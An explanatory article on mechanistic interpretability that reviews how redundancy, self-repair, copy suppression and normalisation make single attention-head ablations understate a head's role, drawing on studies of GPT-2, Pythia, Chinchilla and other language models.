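# What redundant attention heads in large language models mean for circuit analysis

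## Attention heads, circuits and what an ablation measures

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained neural network. In large language models, much of this work is circuit analysis, in which researchers pick one behaviour, look for the parts of the model that produce it, and check their answer by disabling those parts and observing the output. They most often disable attention heads, of which a large model can have thousands. A known weakness of this check is that disabling a single head may change the output little, even though the intact model relied on it, if other heads do the same job or take over when it is disabled.

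### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation in terms that circuit researchers still use. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

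Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer contains many heads working in parallel, and only heads move information from one token position to another. Each head computes weights that determine which positions it copies from, and a separate linear map determines what it copies. An MLP layer works on each position separately, passing its vector through many simple units called neurons. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all. OPT-66B, which Meta released in 2022, has 64 layers of 72 heads, or 4,608.

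Heads add their outputs to the residual stream independently, so removing one head is a well-defined operation that takes one term out of a sum. But the removal also changes the input to every later layer, because those layers work from that sum.

Researchers use the word feature for a direction in a model's activations that represents a concept a person would recognise, such as the text being in French. Heads and neurons need not correspond to such concepts. A head may write many features, including some that many other heads also write.

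### A circuit in GPT-2 small

A circuit is a small set of model components, with the connections between them, that is responsible for one behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) notes that the components are usually heads and whole MLP layers, although some recent work uses neurons or features.

The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. The paper scored the model by its logit margin, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. The margin averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases.

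The circuit they found has 26 heads, and its main line follows a recipe a person could write down:

- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John" and mark the name as a repeat. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, help with the marking.
- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry that mark to the end of the sentence, where it turns the name movers' attention away from "John".
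- Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Two more heads counteract the rest by lowering the score of the right name. To check that name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues ran name tokens through each name mover's copying map. The same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Wang and colleagues then disabled all the name movers at once to see whether they had missed any. The margin fell by only 5%. Other heads were now writing the name to the output, and the researchers labelled the eight most influential backup name movers. Four of the eight had already behaved much like name movers before the intervention, while the other four had behaved in various ways. Anyone relying on this ablation alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly mattered.

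Wang and colleagues also tested the circuit as a whole. Its faithfulness, meaning how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour when run on its own, was good, as it kept 87% of the margin. Completeness is a harder test, which requires that deleting any subset of the circuit's heads does the same damage to the isolated circuit as to the full model. Randomly chosen subsets passed, but a search for bad cases found subsets where the two margins differed by as much as 3.09. Even a circuit that includes eight backups therefore leaves out something the model can use.

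### What goes in the head's place

To ablate a head is to replace its output with something else, and the choice of replacement matters a good deal.

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with a vector of zeros. Zero is not a neutral value, because later layers may depend on the head's average output as a constant offset. Removing that offset gives them inputs unlike those in training, so a head with no role in the task can appear to have one. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) compared zero ablation with the milder mean ablation and found that zero ablation required keeping more components to preserve performance.

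Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes whatever varies across those prompts and keeps whatever they share, so what the experiment tests depends on the choice of prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences containing three unrelated names. If they had averaged over the original sentences, the replacement would still have carried the information that one name occurs twice, because that is true of every sentence in the task.

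Resample ablation replaces a head's output with its output on a different prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example, in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, of running "The Colosseum is in" with some activations taken from "The Louvre is in". The swap changes the landmark but not the grammar, so it tests what a component contributes to identifying the landmark. Single swaps give noisy results, so McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) averaged over 15 replacement prompts in *The Hydra Effect*.

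All three methods mix two kinds of damage, which Li and Janson (2024) call deletion and spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Deletion is the loss of the component's information about the input. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement itself, which may carry misleading information or clash with the outputs of other components. To separate the two, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that does the least harm. Any constant deletes all the information about the input, so if another method also deletes all of it but does more harm, the extra harm must come from spoofing. For the median component on indirect object identification, the least harmful constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. Most of the damage that a standard ablation measures for a typical component therefore comes from the replacement.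 Spoofing tends to make heads look more important than they are, while backups make them look less important, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

### Direct effect and total effect

The total effect of an ablation is the change in the margin when later components are free to respond. The direct effect is the change when every other component is frozen at its original output. McGrath and colleagues take both definitions from the study of causality and apply them to the logit of the model's top answer, but the definitions work equally well for the margin.

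Suppose the margin for "Mary" over "John" is 4.0, of which head A supplies 2.0 and head B, in a later layer, supplies 0.5. These invented figures ignore the rescaling that real models apply before the final scores.

| Contribution to the margin | Intact model | A zeroed, the rest frozen | A zeroed, the rest free to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Everything else | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
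| Logit margin | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.4 |

The direct effect of ablating A is −2.0 and the total effect is −0.6. The difference of 1.4 is head B's response to the ablation, an instance of self-repair. An ordinary ablation experiment measures only the total effect, which is less than a third of A's contribution in the intact model.

Accuracy would be the same in every column, because the margin stays positive and the model still answers "Mary". This is one reason Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the margin for exploratory work. Components add to the margin incrementally, whereas accuracy changes only when an effect crosses a threshold. A flaw of the margin is that it also rises when damage lowers the wrong answer's score.

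The direct effect can also mislead. A duplicate-token head writes at the second "John" and not at the final position, so its direct effect on the answer is zero, even though its total effect through later heads may be large.

### Where the worry about scale comes from

The suspicion that single heads matter less in bigger models grew out of pruning, which means deleting parts of a network so that it needs fewer resources to run. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed heads one at a time in a translation model and in BERT, an early language model from Google. Only 8 of the 96 self-attention heads in the translation model's encoder made a statistically significant difference to the translation score when zeroed, and zeroing half of those raised the score.

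Most heads were dispensable one at a time, but when Michel and colleagues removed heads together, they could delete only about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's before performance dropped sharply. They called a head with no measurable effect "redundant given the rest of the model", and the qualification is easy to overlook. In a recent review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) credit the 2019 paper with showing that 70–90% of BERT's heads are removable, roughly double the 40% it reports.

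Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, measured how many attention heads could be removed from OPT-66B. Testing 4,608 heads one by one on 14 tasks would have taken too much compute, so they estimated each head's importance from gradients, which measure how sensitive the model's loss is to the head's output. They then zeroed heads in steps of 10%, least important first. Average accuracy barely changed until about 70% of the heads were gone. Only about 20% of the MLP layers could be removed with similarly little effect, and fewer when the prompt included worked examples.

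The figures of 40% for BERT and 70% for OPT-66B are weak evidence that the share of removable heads grows with model size. The two models differ in design, training and tasks, and Bansal and colleagues themselves suspected that large models of the time were under-trained. The remaining 30% of OPT-66B's heads also comes to nearly 1,400, almost ten times as many as GPT-2 small has in total. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it covers several sizes of one model family, Qwen3. At 50% pruning, the average score fell from 72.12 to 66.48 for the 32-billion-parameter model and from 65.38 to 47.63 for the 4-billion-parameter model. Larger models do seem to tolerate pruning better, but this method does not prune heads alone, so the result is limited evidence about heads in particular.

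Heads that seem expendable may still be in use. Bansal and colleagues ranked the heads separately for each task, so a head that was expendable for one task could be needed for another. A single ranking averaged over all 14 tasks carried over well to an unseen set of mathematics questions but less well to LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Even the lowest-ranked heads could copy tokens to some extent.

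Benchmark accuracy also misses damage that other measures detect. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) pruned Llama-3.1-8B by 25%. Its average accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell from 0.673 to 0.631, while its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 7.71 to 20.55. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 whole attention layers from five models. Accuracy often held steady while the match between the models' confidence and their accuracy changed.

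Some heads are probably close to idle, at least on the inputs researchers have tried. Sok and colleagues found many heads that direct most of their attention to the marker at the start of the text, and removing any one of them left scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, near the baseline. But a single-head ablation can give the same result for an idle head as for a head with a good backup.

That leaves three questions. Does head ablation become less informative as models grow? What does this mean for safety work, where people may take a failed search for a dangerous mechanism as evidence that none exists? And would another unit of analysis work better than the head?

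Using smaller units can make circuits more specific to a task but less consistent across its examples. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. When the units were heads and MLP layers, much the same components recurred across a task's examples. But ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit, depending on how they scored the components. Circuits built from single neurons were specific to their tasks, but the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit.

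## Why removing one head can understate its role

Ablating a head that a model relies on can have a small effect for two reasons. The computation may be distributed across many heads, each supplying a small part of the result. The model may also self-repair, meaning that later components compensate for most of the missing contribution when a head that supplies a large part is removed.

### Many small parts, or one large part with a backup

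Suppose 20 heads each add 0.15 to a logit margin of 3.0 and nothing else contributes. Removing any one of them leaves 2.85, so the model still answers correctly, and a researcher who looks only for changed answers will conclude that no head matters. Removing ten leaves 1.5, which still gives the right answer, and the margin reaches zero only when all 20 are removed.

Ablation measures the effect of each of these heads correctly. Each head's total effect is 0.15, which matches its direct contribution (the amount it adds directly to the margin), and the 20 effects add up to 3.0. But an effect of 0.15 is hard to distinguish from noise. If the effect of an ablation has a standard deviation of 1 logit across prompts, reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes about 400 prompts. A search that keeps only heads with an effect above 0.2 will miss all 20, no matter how many prompts it uses.

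In the earlier example with heads A and B, the margin is 4.0. Head A contributes 2.0, but when it is removed, head B, in a later layer, adds 1.4 more than usual, so the total effect of removing A is only 0.6. Testing more prompts would not reveal A's full contribution, because 0.6 is the average effect. Removing A lowers the margin by 0.6 and removing B lowers it by 0.5, but removing both lowers it by 2.5, more than the two separate effects combined, because only the 1.5 from everything else remains.

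Redundancy can also exist without any head changing its output when another is removed. Wang and colleagues describe a toy model that runs two identical circuits side by side and combines their results with a logical OR, so either one is enough. Both circuits are active, but removing one does not change the combined result, and the other works exactly as before.

### Erasure and self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model

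To measure how much later layers make up for an ablation, McGrath and colleagues compare each later layer's direct contribution to a logit before and after the ablation and add up the changes. For an ablated attention layer *m* in a model with *L* layers, the compensatory effect is:

CE(*m*) = [sum of ΔDE over attention layers *m*+1 to *L*] + [sum of ΔDE over MLP layers *m* to *L*]

Here ΔDE is a layer's direct contribution in the ablated model minus its direct contribution in the intact one. The MLP sum starts at *m* because each layer's MLP comes after its attention. The same sum can be taken over single heads. In the example, only B's direct contribution changes, from 0.5 to 1.9, so the compensatory effect is 1.4.

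A positive compensatory effect can mean two very different things, as McGrath and colleagues illustrate with two toy models. In both, an early component writes a value *x*, which normally equals the input *u*. A later component adds *f*, and the output is *x* + *f*.

- **Self-repair:** *f* is 0 while *x* equals *u*, and becomes *u* otherwise. If *u* is 2, the intact output is 2 + 0 and the output after zeroing *x* is 0 + 2.
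- **Erasure:** *f* is always −*x*. The intact output is 2 − 2, and the output after zeroing *x* is 0 + 0.

Zeroing *x* leaves the output unchanged in both models, and the compensatory effect is 2 in both. Under self-repair, the early component supplied the entire output, so a total effect of zero badly understates its role. Under erasure, nothing the early component wrote reached the output, so a total effect of zero is a fair measure of its influence and its direct contribution of 2 overstates it.

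McGrath and colleagues looked for both patterns in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's language model Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they ablated each attention layer in turn, removing all its heads at once, and tracked the logit of the model's top answer.

In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. The researchers called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Late MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's logit also lowered it less. These responses were strongest at middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

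Compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance in the changes between the intact and ablated model. This figure measures how closely compensation tracked the layer's direct contribution from prompt to prompt, not how much of the loss was restored. Past layer 13, the amount restored was always less than the amount removed. Almost all of the response at layer 23 came from MLP layers erasing less, rather than from other attention layers, so it provides little evidence about backup heads.

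The pattern did not hold throughout the network. Early attention layers had large total effects but almost no direct contribution, and the last layers had few layers after them to compensate for their removal. Removing a whole attention layer is also a much larger intervention than removing one head, so the 70% figure does not apply to single heads.

### Single heads on ordinary text

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated heads one at a time on ordinary text from The Pile, the dataset used to train the open Pythia models. They used resample ablation, which replaces a head's output with its output on unrelated text. They tested Pythia models of up to 1 billion parameters, GPT-2 small and medium, and Llama-7B, using a million tokens for most of them.

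Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair on the correct token's logit as the total effect minus the direct effect, the same subtraction that gives 1.4 for head A. For each head, they averaged over the 2% of tokens where its direct contribution was largest, because most heads contribute a lot on only a few tokens.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, in every model family and size tested. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it was far smaller than the loss, while on others it was larger, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. One head in Pythia-410M often made large direct contributions, but the effect of removing it bore no clear relation to them. Ablation also sometimes overstated a head's direct contribution, when later components that depended on the head's output did worse without it.

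Some of this repair involves no other head or MLP layer. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a scale that grows with the length of the vector. A head's output often points the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the vector shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, and everything that remains counts for more. For a head with nothing after it except this normalisation step:

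change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

S is the normalization scale before the ablation and S′ is the scale after it. Suppose S/S′ is 1.02, the correct token's logit is 10 and the head contributed 0.5. Removing the head's contribution leaves 9.5, which the new scale raises to 9.69. The logit therefore falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, a drop more than a third smaller than expected, even though no other component changed its output.

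When one head in Pythia-160M was ablated, the normalisation scale shrank on most of the tokens where that head had contributed most: 91% with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Across many layers and models, normalisation offset about 30% of an ablated head's direct contribution. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as only a rough indication, because they capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 to stop extreme values from dominating the average. They also describe it as 30% of self-repair, which is a different quantity from the one they calculated.

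Part of the remaining repair came from a few neurons in later MLP layers. These neurons carry out erasure on a small scale. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The last MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, and the strongest one offset at least 10% of one head's direct contribution on more than 40% of the tokens examined.

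The neurons responsible changed from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens. About 40% of the neurons in the final layer also shifted slightly, but these shifts largely cancelled out. Rushing and Nanda gave no overall share for the sparse neurons because small changes to the set-up could have changed it greatly.

### Copy suppression

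Attention heads can also suppress a prediction, and suppress it less when it weakens. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examines head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that token's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except this, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions over ordinary web text.

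The same head is one of the two that lower the correct name's score in indirect object identification. It attends to that name because the name movers have already predicted it. Without the name movers there is less to suppress, so both heads subtract less and the margin partly recovers. McDougall and colleagues compared every later head's contribution to the margin before and after removing the name movers, and found that these two heads accounted for 39% of the recovery. The drop that Wang and colleagues saw was therefore probably so small in good part because these heads opposed the answer less, and not only because backup heads started supporting it.

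Backup name movers copy whatever name they attend to, but they attend to a name less when the name movers have already copied it. Removing the name movers makes the backup heads attend to the name again. The signal that causes this shift is unclear. When McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' output that directly encodes the predicted name, most backup heads barely changed.

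*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of the repair on this task, dividing the total into weaker suppression, the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and normalisation. Removing the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contributed most to retrieving the right name led to 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.51 came from the net change in other heads and MLP layers, 0.32 from weaker suppression, and 0.14 from normalisation. The suppressing heads reduced the margin by only 0.41 in the intact model, which limits how much repair weaker suppression can provide. When Gupta and colleagues removed 20 or more heads, the other components supplied at least twice as much repair as weaker suppression did. These proportions come from one model and change with model size.

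Gupta and colleagues also showed that these responses cause the recovery. In Pythia-410M, they removed heads that contributed 0.80 to the margin, and the margin rose by 0.07. When they held the main backup heads at their original outputs, the margin fell by 0.08. When they also held the suppressing heads fixed, it fell by 0.73, close to the full 0.80.

Repair can also happen when heads are degraded but not deleted. In a separate test on the same model, Gupta and colleagues used a deliberately crude method to store the weights of ten heads at very low precision. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70, but the margin fell by only 0.54.

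### Does a backup switch on?

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) changed the signal by degrees instead of testing only with the component present and with it gone. They argue that testing just those two conditions creates the impression, also suggested by the word "backup", that a head acts only when another one fails, as in the self-repair toy model.

They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact asserted and had the opposite truth value. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons in steps from their normal activation towards their activation on the partner statement, and measured how much each later unit contributed to the right verdict. The contributions roughly followed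 a straight line:

contribution = baseline + γ × λ

The signal strength λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the key neurons no longer distinguish true from false, and −1 when their signal is reversed. Each later unit has a fixed slope γ. Of the 81 units that the key neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of those, so they pushed harder towards the right answer as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the results at strengths in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed such a line, all with negative slopes.

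In the worked example, suppose head B's contribution is 1.9 − 1.4λ, where λ is the fraction of A's signal that remains. B then contributes 0.5 with A intact and 1.9 with A's signal gone. If A is weakened by 10%, so that it writes 1.8, B adds 0.14 and the margin falls by only 0.06. If B instead stays at 0.5 until A fails, the margin falls by 0.20. Removing A entirely lowers the margin by 0.6 in both cases, so an ordinary ablation cannot distinguish them.

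If B responds like a switch, the intact model depends on A for the full 2.0, so the ablation understates A's role. If B responds linearly, it offsets 70% of any change in A, and 0.6 is a fair measure of A's net influence on the margin. Even then, A writes most of the answer, so a circuit that left it out would misdescribe how the model works.

The linear account is well supported for the task Ahmad and colleagues studied, but that task has a one-word answer. They also chose later units whose weights favour or suppress words connected with truth and falsity, so the ratio of negative to positive slopes may not hold elsewhere. They point out that resample ablation changes the signal by a different amount on every prompt. This could produce some of the scatter that Rushing and Nanda saw even if each response were linear, but nobody has shown that it explains the scatter on ordinary text.

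Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they checked to normalisation, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two percentages have different denominators and come from different interventions. Deleting a head's usual output tends to reduce the norm of the residual stream, whereas moving a neuron towards another natural value doesn't necessarily do so.

### The dropout hypothesis

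Language models do not lose heads in normal use, so it is puzzling that training produces repair. Wang and colleagues suggested that the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network at each step to keep it from depending too heavily on any one part.

Chinchilla is the main evidence that repair does not require dropout. DeepMind trained the 7-billion-parameter model without dropout or the related method of skipping whole layers at random, yet its later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Dropout may still strengthen repair. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in Pythia models, which were also trained without dropout, but it was weaker than in GPT-2. Those models differ from GPT-2 in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dropout. None of these studies ran the clean test of training the same model with and without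 dropout.

Neighbouring layers can oppose each other even in an intact model, in a pattern that conflicts with the dropout hypothesis. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers in seven model families. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of the previous layer's output, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exact opposites). Amplifying a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more, and removing that output sometimes made the next layer write in the missing direction.

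GPT-2 and Phi did not show this standing opposition, and Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may be the reason. The model families differ in too many other ways to confirm this, and the result concerns whole layers rather than individual heads. But if dropout were the main source of compensation, we would expect the models that use it to have this compensating mechanism.

Repair may be a by-product of mechanisms that are useful in the intact model. For instance, copy suppression may help limit overconfidence. McDougall and colleagues found that head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small reduces the model's overconfidence, while most other heads increase it.

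Rushing and Nanda offer a broader explanation, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, several layers may contain heads that can do the same job, and the earliest one does it and leaves a signal that the job is done. Removing that head also removes the signal, so a later head does the job instead. When they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to copy names, which supports the hypothesis. However, they noticed informally that induction heads do not seem to undergo repair. If that holds up, single-head ablation would be more trustworthy for induction heads than for name movers.

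### How much signal remains

Repair is usually partial, so ablation still provides some information, as McGrath and colleagues note about automated circuit searches. Rushing and Nanda add that a search only has to separate important heads from unimportant ones. A few heads matter far more than the rest, so the same heads may still rank highest even if repair greatly reduces the measured effects in proportional terms.

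This argument works if repair affects all heads about equally. In the worked example, components other than A and B supply 1.5 of the margin. Suppose a head C, which has no backup, supplies 0.8 of that 1.5.

| Head | Direct contribution | Margin lost if every head gets 70% repair | Margin lost if only A has a backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

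Equal repair reduces the measured effects but preserves their order. When only A has a backup, C ranks above A, although A writes two and a half times as much to the margin. A search that kept heads with an effect of at least 0.7 would keep C and discard A. Rushing and Nanda accept that uneven repair can put borderline heads on the wrong side of a cut-off, and their measurements show that repair is very uneven. In this example, uneven repair makes even the strongest head, A, borderline.

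Backup heads are easy to miss too. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports one in GPT-2 small whose direct contribution is only 0.07 in the intact model but rises to 0.21 once the main name mover heads are removed.

Comparing a head's total effect with its direct contribution would flag A, since 0.6 is much less than 2.0. It would not help with an S-inhibition head, which affects the answer mainly by directing the name movers' attention. If another head took over that role, both numbers could be close to zero, and the S-inhibition head would appear unimportant. Rushing and Nanda call this a strong limitation of their study, which measures only the repair of direct contributions. Much of a circuit's computation happens in earlier heads that contribute little to the answer directly, and how much repair occurs for those heads is largely unknown.

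## How single-head effects change with model size

If large models spread a computation over more heads than small ones do, removing the same number of heads should do less damage in larger models. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) tested this with induction heads and found that the result depended on the model family. Removing the five strongest induction heads reduced in-context copying by 60.8% in GPT-2 small, 4.7% in GPT-2 medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 large. In the Pythia family, the same removal reduced it by 60.0% in the 160-million-parameter model and by 41.3% in the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

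### Five induction heads

Wang measured copying with prompts that contain 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat of them. No model can predict random tokens, so its loss (the negative log-probability of the right token) is high on the first block. On the repeat, a model can do well by using its induction heads to copy what came next the first time. The measure is the difference between the two:

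induction gain = average loss on the first block − average loss on the repeat

GPT-2 small's loss fell from 12.61 on the first block to 0.21 on the repeat, a gain of 12.40. Ablating its five induction heads raised the loss on the repeat to 7.65 and hardly changed the loss on the first block, so the gain shrank to 4.86. In GPT-2 medium, the same ablation raised the loss on the repeat only from 0.20 to 0.62, and the model still copied almost perfectly.

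Five heads are a smaller share of a larger model, so removing them would do somewhat less damage even if redundancy stayed the same. The last column below shows how much damage there would be if it fell in proportion to the share of heads removed, starting from the smallest model in each family.

| Model | Heads in total | Share removed | Copying destroyed | Expected from the share alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
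| GPT-2 small | 144 | 3.5% | 60.8% | – |
| GPT-2 medium | 384 | 1.3% | 4.7% | 22.8% |
| GPT-2 large | 720 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 12.2% |
| Pythia-160m | 144 | 3.5% | 60.0% | – |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 | 0.5% | 41.3% | 8.4% |

Head share explains at most part of the fall in damage across GPT-2 sizes. From small to medium, the share drops by a factor of less than 3 while the damage drops by a factor of 13. From medium to large, the share nearly halves but the damage barely changes. In Pythia-2.8B, the damage is about five times the figure expected from head share. Parameter count explains the results no better, since Pythia-2.8B is roughly eight times the size of GPT-2 medium, yet its five heads matter far more.

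It is unclear why the families differ. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 small was also trained with it and is far more affected than the larger GPT-2 models.

The choice of heads may also partly explain the small effects in GPT-2 medium and large. Wang ranked heads by how strongly they attended from each repeated token to the token after its earlier occurrence. A head can attend to the right token and still contribute little to the model's prediction, so the five top-ranked heads in these models may not be the five that do most of the copying. Wang attributes the small effects to compensation by other heads, which is plausible, but the experiment did not compare the heads' total effects with their direct contributions.

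The Pythia trend also has an unreliable starting point, because Pythia-160m copied badly even with all its heads intact. Its loss on the repeat was 7.33, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for the other models.

### The heads around the five

Wang then removed much larger groups of heads. Using only the model's weights, Wang scored how closely the directions each head writes to match the directions that later heads read from. Wang linked the best-matched pairs to form a graph, then used a standard algorithm to split it into communities, which are groups of heads with many links among themselves. In GPT-2 small, one community of 30 heads contains all five induction heads. The table gives the share of copying lost in each model after removing the corresponding community, with and without its induction heads, and after removing random sets of heads of the same size.

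| Model | Community size | Community without its induction heads | Whole community | Random heads, same layers | Random heads outside the community, any layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 72.9% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 102.0% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 | 92.1% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 96.9% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

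A figure above 100% means that the model did worse on the repeat than on the first block.

GPT-2 medium is the clearest case of hidden importance. Removing the five induction heads reduced the gain by 4.7% when the other 42 heads in the community were intact. Once those 42 had been removed, also removing the five lowered it by another 18 percentage points. The five heads could do a fair amount of copying, which did not show up when they were tested alone.

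Even GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, has enough redundancy for a search that tests one head at a time to miss important heads. Its community includes a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one. Judging by the weights, this head is the strongest supplier of the signal that induction heads use to find the right position. Removing it alone reduced the gain by only 1.9%. Removing every community head except this one and the five, 24 heads in total, reduced the gain by 13.5%, which is within the range of the random controls for that set. Removing those 24 heads and the previous-token head together reduced it by 72.9%.

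The controls get worse as the models get larger. GPT-2 large's community makes up a quarter of its heads, and removing random sets of that size destroyed more than 20% of the gain. Removing the community also raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, compared with 0.5 in GPT-2 small, which means much of the damage was general.

In Pythia-2.8B, the community takes up more than half the heads in 17 layers. A random control set with the same number of heads in each layer therefore had to include some of the community's heads, and 222 of its 443 heads came from the community. Removing this set destroyed 90.5% of the gain, almost as much as removing the community. The comparison cannot show whether copying depends on these particular heads or would fail after removing any set of that many heads from the same layers. The other control removed 443 of the 581 heads outside the community, chosen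 from any layer, and destroyed only 2.9% of the gain. Copying therefore does not need most of the heads outside the community, but those heads are largely in different layers, so this control does not answer the question either.

The growth from 30 to 443 heads is not evidence that copying needs 443 heads, because the algorithm grouped heads into communities using only their weights, and Wang did not trim the communities to the heads that copying requires. A 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model was too large for the ablation hardware, so in that model Wang tested only the effect of deleting two directions from the residual stream.

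### Six heads against eleven

Xu (2026) counted induction heads more directly in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*. For each head, Xu divided the attention it paid to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token by the attention that position would get if the head spread its attention evenly. Heads with a ratio, or selectivity, of at least 50 counted as induction heads. A GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters had 6 such heads out of 144, and Pythia-410M had 11 out of 384. The most selective head in the larger model had a selectivity of 203, compared with 681 in the smaller model.

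Xu's first attempts to disable induction in Pythia-410M removed only a few heads and left some of the ability intact. There were two possible explanations:

- **Dilution:** induction heads in the larger model are less selective, so even a well-aimed ablation captures less of the mechanism.
- **Distribution:** the mechanism is intact but spread over more heads, and the ablations missed some of them.

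If the ability to complete a repeated pattern is distributed across the selective heads, removing all of them should eliminate it. Xu tested this with 2,000 prompts in which a random token A is followed by a random token B, and A appears again at the end, so the correct continuation is B. The intact model gave B as its top answer 3.7% of the time. Zeroing three heads reduced this to 0.85%, zeroing the eight heads with a selectivity of at least 100 reduced it to 0.10%, and zeroing all 11 reduced it to zero. Xu concluded that the ability was distributed across these heads.

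The evidence for that conclusion is weak. An accuracy of 3.7% is 74 correct answers out of 2,000, and the last three heads account for two of them. Removing the first three heads had already eliminated 77% of the correct answers, and Xu halved the accuracy by zeroing just one head. Induction in Pythia-410M may involve more heads than in the smaller model, but it still depends mostly on a few of them. The two models also differ in training data and code, and Xu elsewhere counts three to six heads in the smaller model, depending on the threshold.

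The number of induction heads also does not keep rising with model size. At the same threshold of 50, Pythia-1B has 3 induction heads out of 128, and OLMo-1B, an open model from a different developer, has 3 out of 256. OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token, has 4 out of 256. Removing these heads eliminated at least 94% of each model's correct answers.

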